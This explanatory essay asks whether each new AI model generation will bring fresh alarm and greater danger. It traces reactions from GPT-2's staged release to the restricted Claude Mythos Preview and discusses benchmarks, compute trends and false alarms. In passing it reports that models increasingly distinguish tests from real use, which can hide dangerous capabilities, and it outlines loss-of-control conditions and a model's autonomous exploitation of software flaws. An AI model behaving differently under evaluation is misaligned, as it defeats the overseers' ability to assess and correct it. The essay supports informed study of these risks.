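# Capability growth between AI model generations, and the forecast that each new system will cause new alarm

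## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write coherent paragraphs of English. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full version, for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and send spam at scale. In April 2026 Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, withheld a program called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

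Both programs are generative AI models, which are software that learns from a very large number of examples to produce text, images, code or other output. Several models released between them met with similar warnings. Some observers conclude that the same alarm will return with every new model and that far greater danger is only a few years off. Others conclude that the warnings have lost credibility. They can point to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in full after nine months, when the feared harms had not appeared, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

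### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for expecting repeated alarm and rising danger runs as follows:

1. Each new generation of models is more capable than the last.
2. New capability includes new ways to do harm.
3. So each release causes new alarm.
4. The growth in capability will continue.
5. So danger will be much greater within a few years.

Each generation is more capable than the last almost by definition. A *model generation* is a new model or family of models that its developer presents as a clear step beyond the last, and developers do not present weaker models that way. The size of the step remains an open question.

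The link between capability and new ways to do harm is also fairly secure, because many skills can be used for good or bad ends. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped produce, observes that systems that write working code also help people create malware. Anthropic makes the same point about Mythos Preview, which can find flaws for intruders as well as for engineers who want to repair them.

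The conclusions are less well supported than the premises. A new capability causes alarm only if people notice it and mind it. Past growth supports the forecast of continued growth but doesn't guarantee it. The final step also needs a premise missing from the list, that safeguards and defences will improve more slowly than the models. Much of the disagreement is about that premise.

"Much greater danger" needs a scale as well. Anthropic uses two definitions of catastrophic risk. Its voluntary safety policy covers existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while its framework for complying with regulation also covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage. A reader could reasonably accept the forecast at the lower threshold and reject it at the higher one.

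### Three claims that can come apart

The argument contains three claims that people often defend or attack as one. The *recurrence claim* is that each new generation will cause new alarm. The *growth claim* is that capability will keep rising at about the measured rate or faster. The *danger claim* is that this growth will bring much greater danger within a few years.

New AI systems can cause new alarm even when capabilities are not growing. If models stopped improving and a company released a voice-cloning tool that was no better than its rivals but free, people would still warn about fraud.

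Capabilities can also keep growing without causing alarm. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad problems, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 42.3%. If that had been the only gain, few people would have called for the company to withhold the model.

Mythos Preview is an example of capability growing without much greater danger, at least in its developer's judgement. Anthropic called it significantly more capable than Opus 4.6 but still rated catastrophic risk as low. The company added that keeping the risk low could become a major challenge if capabilities kept advancing rapidly.

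People usually see GPT-2 as a case of alarm without danger. A *false alarm* is a warning of harm that did not occur, though the warning may have been reasonable at the time. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi says that GPT-2 was harmless, but that OpenAI did not know what it had in 2019 and the concern made sense then.

Danger can also increase without causing alarm. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice until after release. The forecast of new alarm would then be wrong at the time of release, even though the new system was more dangerous.

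The danger claim depends on the growth claim because it names growth as the cause. Danger could also increase for other reasons, such as *distillation*, in which developers train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a powerful one. This makes existing abilities available to many more people. Proof that the best models had stopped improving would refute the danger claim as stated, but it would not reduce the danger from distillation.

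### Models, compute and benchmarks

GPT-2 is a simple example of how a generative model is made. OpenAI collected about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages and trained the model to predict each next word from all the words before it. When a prediction was wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusted the model's *parameters*, the numbers that control how strongly the units of its network affect one another. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

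GPT-2 acquired some ability to translate and summarise without being programmed to do either, because ordinary web text contains examples of both. Developers largely discover a new model's skills, both useful and harmful, by testing the finished product rather than choosing them in advance.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs probably used more than 10^26 FLOP by 2025, and that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Five years at that rate multiplies compute by roughly 3,000. The growth claim, however, is about the capabilities of the trained models, which compute does not measure.

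Researchers mostly measure output with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that can be given to many models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is a set of PhD-level science questions. Benchmark scores have known faults. Some models' training data included the test questions, and high scores often overstate how useful a model is in messy real work, a mismatch that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". *Saturation* occurs when scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer distinguishes between models. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. The model solved them all every time, and the company concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the strongest models. Other measures, such as the length of task that a model can finish, are partly an attempt to avoid this problem.

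Version numbers are a poor unit of progress because, even within one company, the change in training inputs from one version to the next varies widely. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor, GPT, and more than ten times the training data. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Bengio and colleagues, yet it scores higher on a range of benchmarks.

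The measured improvement from one model to the next depends on the test. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the Olympiad score rose by 55 percentage points, but the GPQA Diamond score, which had little room left to rise, went only from 91.3% to 94.6%, as The Decoder reports from Anthropic's figures. A model's ability can also vary while its name stays the same. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the same model does better on hard problems when its operator pays for more of those steps.

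### Why capability is not danger

A model's capability is what it can do when someone competent tries to get the most out of it. Danger is the likelihood and severity of harm, which depend on people and institutions as well as on the model.

The same gain in capability can raise or lower the number of successful computer intrusions, depending on who uses the model and for what. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year attempt one kind of intrusion and 1% succeed, which gives 10 successes. A new model triples its users' chance of success. If all 1,000 people use it, successes rise to 30. If the developer restricts access so that only 100 of them can use it, the total is 12 (three from those with the model and nine from the rest). If defenders then use the same model to close enough holes to halve everyone's chances, the total falls to 6, fewer than before the model existed.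 Now suppose instead that there are no restrictions or new defenses, and the model also draws in 4,000 beginners who would never otherwise have tried. With all 5,000 people succeeding 3% of the time, the total is 150.

Anthropic controlled access to Mythos Preview by giving it to organisations that maintain important software, requiring them to use it only for cybersecurity, and monitoring that use. These are *safeguards*, measures that limit what people can do with a capable model or what the model itself can do. Built-in refusals are another example.

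Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. Anthropic cautions that in biology, the real risk from measured uplift also depends on hands-on laboratory skill, the practical constraints of an operation and the difficulty of obtaining materials, all of which are hard to quantify.

Defences outside the developer's control also matter. Bengio and colleagues give examples ranging from screening orders for synthetic DNA to multi-factor login, and they leave open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. Test results should be interpreted in light of the defences the model faced. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could carry out a complete attack on a small simulated company network, but it failed to complete another simulation built around industrial control equipment. Neither simulation had active defenders.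 The testers also treated their results as a lower bound, because performance was still improving when the model reached its computing limit.

Risk also depends on how the model tends to behave. *Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Bengio and colleagues name three requirements for it: the system must have the capability to undermine control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A better-behaved model can still pose more risk. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date, meaning the one that most reliably acts as its makers intend, but also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk. The company compares it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on far more dangerous climbs. Similarly, users give a more capable model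 harder work and more powerful tools, and they watch it less closely.

Capability still matters. If a model cannot produce a working exploit, nobody can use it to get one. Growth in capability therefore widens the range of possible harms, though it does not by itself determine how many of them happen.

### Two curves that start alike

The growth claim is that capability will keep growing at the same pace, which is much stronger than the claim that it will rise. In *exponential* growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, so its *doubling time* stays constant. *Sigmoid*, or S-shaped, growth starts the same way but slows as it nears a ceiling.

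A standard S-curve that starts at 1, doubles about once a year at first, and levels off at a ceiling K has the value K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t)) after t years. The table compares two such curves with pure doubling.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72.1 |
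| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91.2 |

After four years, the curve with the higher ceiling differs from the exponential by less than 2%, and the one with the lower ceiling by only 13%, which noisy measurements could easily hide. After ten years, the exponential is eleven times as high as the lower curve. Someone with only the first four years of data could not confidently tell which curve growth would follow. Evidence for a ceiling would have to come from elsewhere, for example from limits on chips, energy, data or money.

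Some past technologies kept improving for decades, while others levelled off. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical parallel. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades. Antibiotic discovery slowed after its early successes, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially because new methods kept replacing old ones. The sequencing case suggests that progress can continue after one method reaches its limit, since a new method may have a higher one.

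Flattening benchmark curves are commonly misread. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so every benchmark curve flattens eventually, and the flattening may reflect the limits of the test more than those of the models. It is also a common mistake to treat an S-curve as reassuring in itself, because growth that later levels off can still reach a dangerous level almost as soon as exponential growth would. If some serious harm became possible at a level of 50 on the scale above, the exponential would reach it after 5.6 years, the curve with the higher ceiling after 5.7 and the curve with the lower ceiling after 6.6.

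### Which evidence bears on which claim

Past reactions to successive models are evidence about whether each new system will cause new alarm. We can learn little from them about danger until we work out how much a run of false alarms should lower our belief in the next warning. That is a problem of inference, which more history alone will not settle.

Evidence on the growth claim comes from scaling experiments, in which researchers train models of increasing size and fit a formula to their errors, from measurements of capability across generations, and from studies of what might slow the trend. Tests of dangerous capabilities link growth to danger because they can show that harmful skills are rising along with general ones, but not who will use those skills or against what defences. Misuse and accidents outside the laboratory are the most direct evidence on the danger claim, but the slowest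 to arrive, since capabilities change faster than anyone can collect and assess data on their effects. Expert forecasts cover both growth and danger, and deserve about as much weight as the accuracy of earlier forecasts justifies.

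## How people reacted to successive models, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

Past releases are a fair test of the claim that each new model generation will cause new alarm only if they include models that caused little stir, because a list of famous warnings would confirm the claim automatically. "Alarm" can also refer to different people's reactions. A model's developers may worry while other researchers laugh at them, and editors may run frightening headlines about a risk that the developers raised only tentatively.

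| Model | Stated worry | Evidence offered at the time | What the developer did | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam | Text samples and benchmark scores, but no study of misuse | Published a small version, then three larger ones over nine months | Alarmed headlines; many researchers called it hype |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | No prominent warning at launch | A research paper with samples | Published the paper, then offered access through an online interface | Little interest at first |
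| GPT-4, March 2023 | Unknown abilities and misuses; stronger successors | A technical report without details of size or training | Offered access but kept the technical details secret | An open letter asking for a pause; complaints about secrecy |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons | The company's own tests, which were inconclusive | Released it widely with extra safeguards | Mostly disappointment |
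| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Intruders could find and exploit software flaws | Specific flaws in widely used software, and test results | Limited access to selected organisations for defensive work | Some suspicion of marketing, but also outside support for the caution |

The forecast that each new system will cause new alarm is wrong if taken literally, because neither GPT-3 nor GPT-5 set off a wave of alarm like the one over GPT-2. The cases do fit a weaker claim, that alarm returns every few years. But we can't use them to estimate how often it will return, because they are well-known releases and not a random sample of the models published since 2019.

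### OpenAI's wording and the headlines

The phrase "too dangerous to release", which people still associate with GPT-2, does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019. OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It listed ways people might misuse "these models" but did not claim that anyone was about to misuse GPT-2 in those ways.

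The announcement also described the model's weaknesses. GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on topics that appeared often in its training data, such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, is one of the seven listed authors. He shares responsibility for the warning, but nothing in the announcement indicates that he wrote the famous phrase.

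The stronger version spread through the press. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance under embargo, so a burst of articles appeared on the same day. About half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such systems in general, and The Next Web blamed this mixture for much of the confusion. OpenAI's representatives later said that they had been unsure GPT-2 was safe but had not known it to be dangerous, and that they were more worried about text generators in general.

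Headlines said that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", and the claim persisted despite being corrected. The Decoder repeated it at the start of its 2026 article on Mythos Preview.

The difference in wording affects what counts as a false alarm. OpenAI said that people might misuse models of this kind and that it could not yet judge the risk. The uneventful months after GPT-2's full release are much weaker evidence against that claim than they would be against a prediction that publishing the model would cause serious harm.

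### The objections of 2019

In 2019, critics, including many academic AI researchers, called OpenAI's claims about GPT-2 overblown or disingenuous, according to Fortune (2025). Some suspected a publicity stunt. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, jokingly asked whether people should stop making babies, since every new human could also spread fake news.

The academics also argued on technical grounds that GPT-2 didn't deserve news coverage, because it was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months before. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, agreed that the method was no great leap but thought his colleagues had missed the point, because showing that something can be done is often the most important step in a technology's development. He had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models and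 had warned about their misuse for some time, but people outside the field took notice only when OpenAI showed what a large one could do.

Howard also estimated what it would cost someone else to build the same model. A rented server with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train such models) cost about $5,300 a month. He guessed that training a copy of GPT-2 would take ten of those servers for a month, or roughly $50,000, and perhaps twice that after allowing for mistakes. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight GPUs for about $20,000.

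These sums weaken the case for withholding the model. A foreign government that wanted to influence an election could easily find $100,000, but a small research group that wanted to study defences might not. Howard still saw some value in the delay. He compared a sudden release to a "zero-day" in computer security, a flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has time to prepare. When asked whether OpenAI should release the model, he said he did not know.

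The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected less to the decision than to the way OpenAI had made and presented it. The company published a bullet-point list of risks without a rigorous assessment, and let a few journalists, but not researchers, try the full model. Outsiders therefore had no good way to check how capable or worrying the model was.

EFF also criticized the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. With GPT-2, no one could fix society's vulnerability to fake text in this way, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF argued that waiting would only increase the risk, since powerful institutions would reproduce the work while the public still knew little about it.

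AI specialists disagreed about whether OpenAI should release its full language model. The Gradient published an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, urging the company to do so. The magazine also published *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to consider how people would misuse what they released.

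### What OpenAI learned from the staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called a *staged release*, publishing larger versions step by step so that it could watch what people did with each. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the sequence:

- February: 124 million parameters
- May: 355 million
- August: 774 million
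- November: the full 1.5 billion

OpenAI also gave four universities and research centres access to the larger versions under legal agreements or through a secure interface. These institutions studied how readers respond to the text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and how well software could detect its output.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. In the final results, which OpenAI published in November, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last doubling in size added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI treated as a reason to release the full model.

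That reasoning covers only the risk added by the last step. The full model could still have been harmful, since readers already found the version published in August quite convincing. This is a weakness of staged releases, because each version needs to look only slightly riskier than the one already available. The credibility score rose by 0.84 points between May's model and November's, and most of that increase came with the August model.

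In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, OpenAI reported in August. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 articles from the model's output to imitate how a disinformation team would work. The 72% figure therefore reflects GPT-2 with a human editor, which is probably the more realistic threat, but it is a weaker measure of what the model could do alone.

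Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested a more specific misuse by training GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. They showed that it could then generate propaganda for each ideology. This was evidence that misuse was possible, but it did not establish how many extremists would try it or whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

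OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider this good enough for the detector to be used on its own. To see why, suppose that a model wrote 1% of a million posts, and that a detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the posts that people wrote. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. A detector that was right 99.9% of the time on both kinds would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and only 990 human ones. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

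OpenAI looked for real misuse of GPT-2 on websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into unskilled users, people with moderate programming ability, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. They found some people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone was writing code for it. These people showed little technical understanding, and their discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers thought that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, which would mean that the warning had helped to interest potential abusers.

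OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This finding is useful for the two less skilled groups, whose conversations are often public, but nearly worthless for state-backed groups, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

OpenAI's caution probably does not explain the lack of misuse during most of the period after August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, had recreated an open version, so OpenAI's head start was about six months. Larger models also appeared before OpenAI had finished releasing its own. The delay was therefore useful mostly for research and discussion.

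MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported disagreement among specialists about whether the staged release was worthwhile. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, called it a useful experiment. Cohen argued that it had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text from similar models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little in this case but might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had released a model in stages, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

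### Jack Clark's second look

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and the public face of the GPT-2 decision. In *Import AI 375*, published five years after the announcement, Clark (2024) compared the forecasts with what had happened.

Clark concluded that all the listed misuses had occurred, but mostly much later and with far better systems. They had also done less damage than he had expected, at least by 2024. He thought the most disruptive use so far was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade text to earn money online. He attributed this to the ordinary incentives of the internet rather than a malicious plan.

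He traced part of the error to the kind of attacker he and his colleagues had imagined. They had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, but very few organisations had comparable skill. Misuse spread when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone else to use. Solaiman and colleagues had come close to predicting this in 2019, when they warned that an easy public interface for producing text at scale could enable unskilled abusers, and added that nobody could say when one would appear.

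Clark also conceded that OpenAI had done too few experiments. It had warned of online impersonation, for example, without testing whether GPT-2 could do it. The study of fake and real news articles was the exception, and he thought it had given the discussion some basis in fact.

The slow release may have backfired. Clark suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because the secrecy made them want to prove the company wrong. Solaiman and colleagues provide some support for this, reporting that one student group published a similar model partly to show that it could be done. Others were more cautious. The makers of GROVER, a similar text generator, held back their larger versions, and a student in Munich who had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 changed his mind after talking to researchers.

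A longer delay would have failed anyway because training costs were falling. Clark started from a rough public estimate that training GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019, and doubled it to be safe. He roughly calculated that the same training cost about $250 in 2024, and doubled that too. With or without the doubling, the cost fell by a factor of 200 in five years.

By 2024 Clark doubted proposals to license AI developers or halt development worldwide, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them and the forecasts used to justify such powers had a poor record on timing. He still supported the GPT-2 announcement's suggestion that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

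Clark had helped make the decision and by 2024 was a leader of a competing AI company, so he was not a neutral judge. His admissions of mistakes are more persuasive than his estimate of how little harm had followed, for which he offers no figures. If he is right, the warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 in 2019, but that term describes it poorly as a warning about the line of models GPT-2 began.

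### GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

GPT-3's release caused far less commotion than GPT-2's had the year before, which is strong evidence against the idea that alarm follows technical progress. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, and wrote much better. Yet OpenAI published it in May 2020 without a blog post or press campaign, and the essay *Scaling hypothesis* describes remarkably little interest from researchers and hardly any public discussion. Wider attention could still come once outsiders had tried the model.

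OpenAI also changed how it controlled access with GPT-3. It kept the model on its own computers and let customers send requests through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets one program use another. This arrangement allows a developer to monitor use and cut off abusers, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. The Decoder describes a broader industry shift from withholding models to releasing them with safeguards, although some companies, such as Meta, published models for download.

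With GPT-4, in March 2023, much of the anger was about secrecy. *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023), a widely shared online thread, quoted a passage from the model's technical report in which OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, training data, hardware or training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Outsiders could not tell how much of the secrecy was for safety and how much was to keep rivals from catching up.

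Clark, by then at Anthropic, raised a different worry. In a remark collected on the developer Simon Willison's page *4 items tagged “jackclark”*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do, so nobody knew the full range of plausible misuses either. This warning would apply to almost any large new model and, unlike the list of harms for GPT-2, contains no specific prediction that later events could refute.

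The best-known reaction to GPT-4 came eight days after its release, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories saw the model as a sign of what might come next and were alarmed by the direction and speed of development. They did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. No leading developer announced such a pause in response.

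The letter is hard to use as evidence for the recurrence claim because, although GPT-4 clearly prompted it, its signatories mostly feared harm from later systems. The fact that GPT-4 caused no disaster is therefore only weak evidence against their fears, and it doesn't support them either.

GPT-5 got a very different response in August 2025. Many users and commentators thought it was a smaller advance than OpenAI had led them to expect, and some wanted an older model back. Their disappointment came partly from those expectations, since GPT-5 scored higher than its predecessors on a range of benchmarks.

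As a precaution, OpenAI treated the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering as potentially able to help a novice cause serious biological harm. It had no definitive evidence of this, but it added safeguards. This was a more serious formal warning than the one it gave for GPT-2, yet much of the public conversation was about whether the product was good enough, so nobody could have predicted the warning from the level of public alarm.

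### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, published a 20,000-word essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", in January 2026, about three months before Mythos Preview. In it he questioned whether society was mature enough for the power that AI would bring. Fortune (2026) noted that he had been warning of catastrophic risks for years. The essay attracted great attention although it was not about any particular release, so a burst of alarm can occur without a new model.

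In April Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder lists eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and reports that more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

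The company planned to try out new safeguards on a less risky model before making models of Mythos's class widely available.

Anthropic offered better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019. Its examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. A program's maintainers can check such a claim against the code, but nobody could have checked in the same way whether GPT-2 would damage public debate. Outsiders still had to rely on Anthropic for broader claims, such as its count of thousands of serious flaws.

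EFF's old complaint about "responsible disclosure" also has less force here. The makers of browsers and operating systems can repair the flaws that a model finds, so a few months of restricted access can make the public safer. The comparison with ordinary disclosure is still imperfect, because the model can find more flaws after one is repaired, including flaws in software that nobody maintains.

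Some people still suspected that the caution was marketing. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was justified this time. He also wanted OpenAI to join the defensive effort, because its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws. Replication had raised the same problem in 2019, since restricting one model protects people only until competitors' models can do much of the same work.

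Other security specialists had noticed a change before Anthropic's announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-generated security reports had been obviously wrong until they suddenly improved. Thomas Ptacek argued in an essay in late March that AI agents would change the practice and economics of finding and exploiting flaws. Both men were describing AI tools in general, so their observations are independent evidence of a trend but don't verify Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. Nicholas Carlini was more enthusiastic, saying he had found more bugs in a few weeks than in the rest of his life, but he was an Anthropic employee.

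### Why some releases cause alarm and others do not

People seem to become alarmed when a model's gain is easy to see and has an obvious harmful use. GPT-2's fake news stories met that condition in 2019, and working attacks on browsers met it in 2026. The size of the gain alone could explain the alarm over Mythos Preview and part of the alarm over GPT-2, which set new records on seven of the eight language tasks that OpenAI used to test it. It doesn't explain the milder reaction to GPT-3, which was also a large advance.

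Another possible explanation for the alarm is publicity. A developer that warns about its own product also tells customers and investors how powerful the product is. OpenAI's advance briefing of journalists in 2019 certainly increased the coverage, whatever its purpose. But if alarm were mainly a sales technique, OpenAI would probably have used it for GPT-3, a stronger model and the one it went on to offer to customers. The company may well have learned from the hostile reaction to GPT-2, which Clark calls "extremely unpopular", but that would mean such warnings also hurt the developers who give them.

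Knowing whether a company is sincere doesn't help much in judging its warning, because a sincere warning can be wrong and one that serves the company's interests can be correct. Willison separates motive from accuracy in commenting on Mythos Preview. The evidence that a developer lets others inspect is a better guide than its motives.

Some writers explain the pattern as a "tech panic cycle", in which fear of an unfamiliar technology grows as journalists, campaigners and politicians repeat one another's warnings, then fades as people get used to it. The headlines about GPT-2 fit the first half of the cycle. The decline in forum discussion within about three months fits the second half, as does the calm reception of GPT-3, which did more of what GPT-2 had already done.

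Yet the cycle predicts *less* alarm with each generation of a familiar technology, unless something makes the technology seem new again. GPT-4 and Mythos Preview could be such exceptions, GPT-4 because its abilities seemed so broad and Mythos Preview because it was so good at breaking into software. An account this flexible can explain almost any sequence of reactions afterwards, so it is of limited use for predicting whether the next release will cause alarm. It also doesn't help decide whether a particular fear is justified, since people can repeat one another's warnings about a real danger too.

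The decision to withhold a model may cause much of the alarm. GPT-2 and Mythos Preview are the two models in the table that their developers held back, and both set off arguments about danger straight away. The Next Web observed that coverage of GPT-2 immediately focused on the withheld model, with little about the research. However, developers hold back the models that worry them, so it is hard to tell whether the alarm came from the withholding or from the model. Comparing two similar models, one withheld and one published, would help.

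In August 2019 Nvidia trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI gave it a single line in its own timeline of events. By November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models than GPT-2 since August, but few people now mention any of them in discussions of AI alarm. The comparison is rough, because a larger model is not necessarily more capable or more dangerous, but it suggests that OpenAI's warning and its decision to withhold GPT-2 mattered more to the reaction than the model's size.

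People remember GPT-2 because of the argument over it, and journalists return to it whenever another company restricts a model. Releases that passed quietly are forgotten, so a history based on memorable warnings will overstate how regularly alarm accompanies progress. Even those who took part disagree about the past. In 2025 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped to write the GPT-2 announcement, accused the company of rewriting its safety history.

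No single explanation covers all five cases. Alarm is most likely when a model has a visible new ability with an obvious harmful use, and its developer or a group of experts draws attention to it. Those conditions will probably occur again, which supports the forecast of some future alarm, but they need not occur with every generation.

### Whether public concern rises with each release

Headlines, open letters and researchers' posts reveal little about how the general public reacted, since most people may never have heard of a given model. Pollsters could measure public reaction by asking comparable groups the same question shortly before and after several releases, including ones that drew little attention, but no known series of polls does this.

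Annual surveys that repeat a question about AI can show whether concern is rising over the long run. They cannot show whether a particular model caused a rise, because several models may come out between two rounds, along with news about jobs, schools and fraud. People may also become more worried because they have started to use AI at work, which could happen in a year without any important release. Even a clear upward trend would therefore not test the forecast that each new system will cause new alarm.

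## What a series of alarms without disaster can show

The alarm over GPT-2 is the standard example of a false alarm. Companies have since released far more powerful models "without unleashing Armageddon", as Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* puts it. Many people conclude from this that the next warning deserves less trust than the last. They compare those who warn about AI to the boy in Aesop's fable who cried "wolf" so often that the villagers ignored him when a wolf came.

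The strongest form of this objection concerns the people who give the warnings. Anyone who warns about a particular model is claiming to recognise danger before it does harm, and each release tests that ability. If they had it, harm should have followed at least some of their warnings. After enough releases without harm, a listener can reasonably suspect that any new model would have alarmed them. Their warnings would then be a poor guide to which models are dangerous, even if some models are.

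The objection is stronger when whoever gives the warning benefits from it. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that the company was using fear to get rules that favored it. If Anthropic would have said the same about a harmless model, its warning is not evidence of danger. Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* offers the partial answer that withholding Claude Mythos Preview cost Anthropic revenue, which suggests that the company believed its warning.

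### The doctor and the experimental drug

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to this kind of argument in a 2024 Astral Codex Ten post, *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor accepts that 100 mg was safe but advises against going higher, and the same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

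The doctor said only that the next dose might be dangerous, so a safe dose didn't prove the warning wrong. Alexander thought critics of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, were making the patient's mistake when they complained that safety advocates had panicked over models trained with 10^23 FLOP, then 10^24, and now 10^25. He replied that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. If a dangerous level exists and nobody knows where it is, checking each new model makes sense even though the first several checks will probably find nothing.

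He also describes a case in which the reply fails. "Penny Panic" says before every election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. They win several times and no dictatorship follows. Nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election, so Penny can't claim, as the doctor can, that the danger was growing all along, and her listeners should gradually stop believing her.

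Even then, they should return to the estimate they held before she spoke, not to a lower one. Alexander uses the example of Fidel Castro. When a pundit wrongly announces that Castro is about to die, the sensible response is to return to the actuarial table for a man of his age, where the risk of death still rises every year. Likewise, a discredited warning about AI removes one reason for fear but isn't evidence that AI is safe.

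### How much each safe release should count

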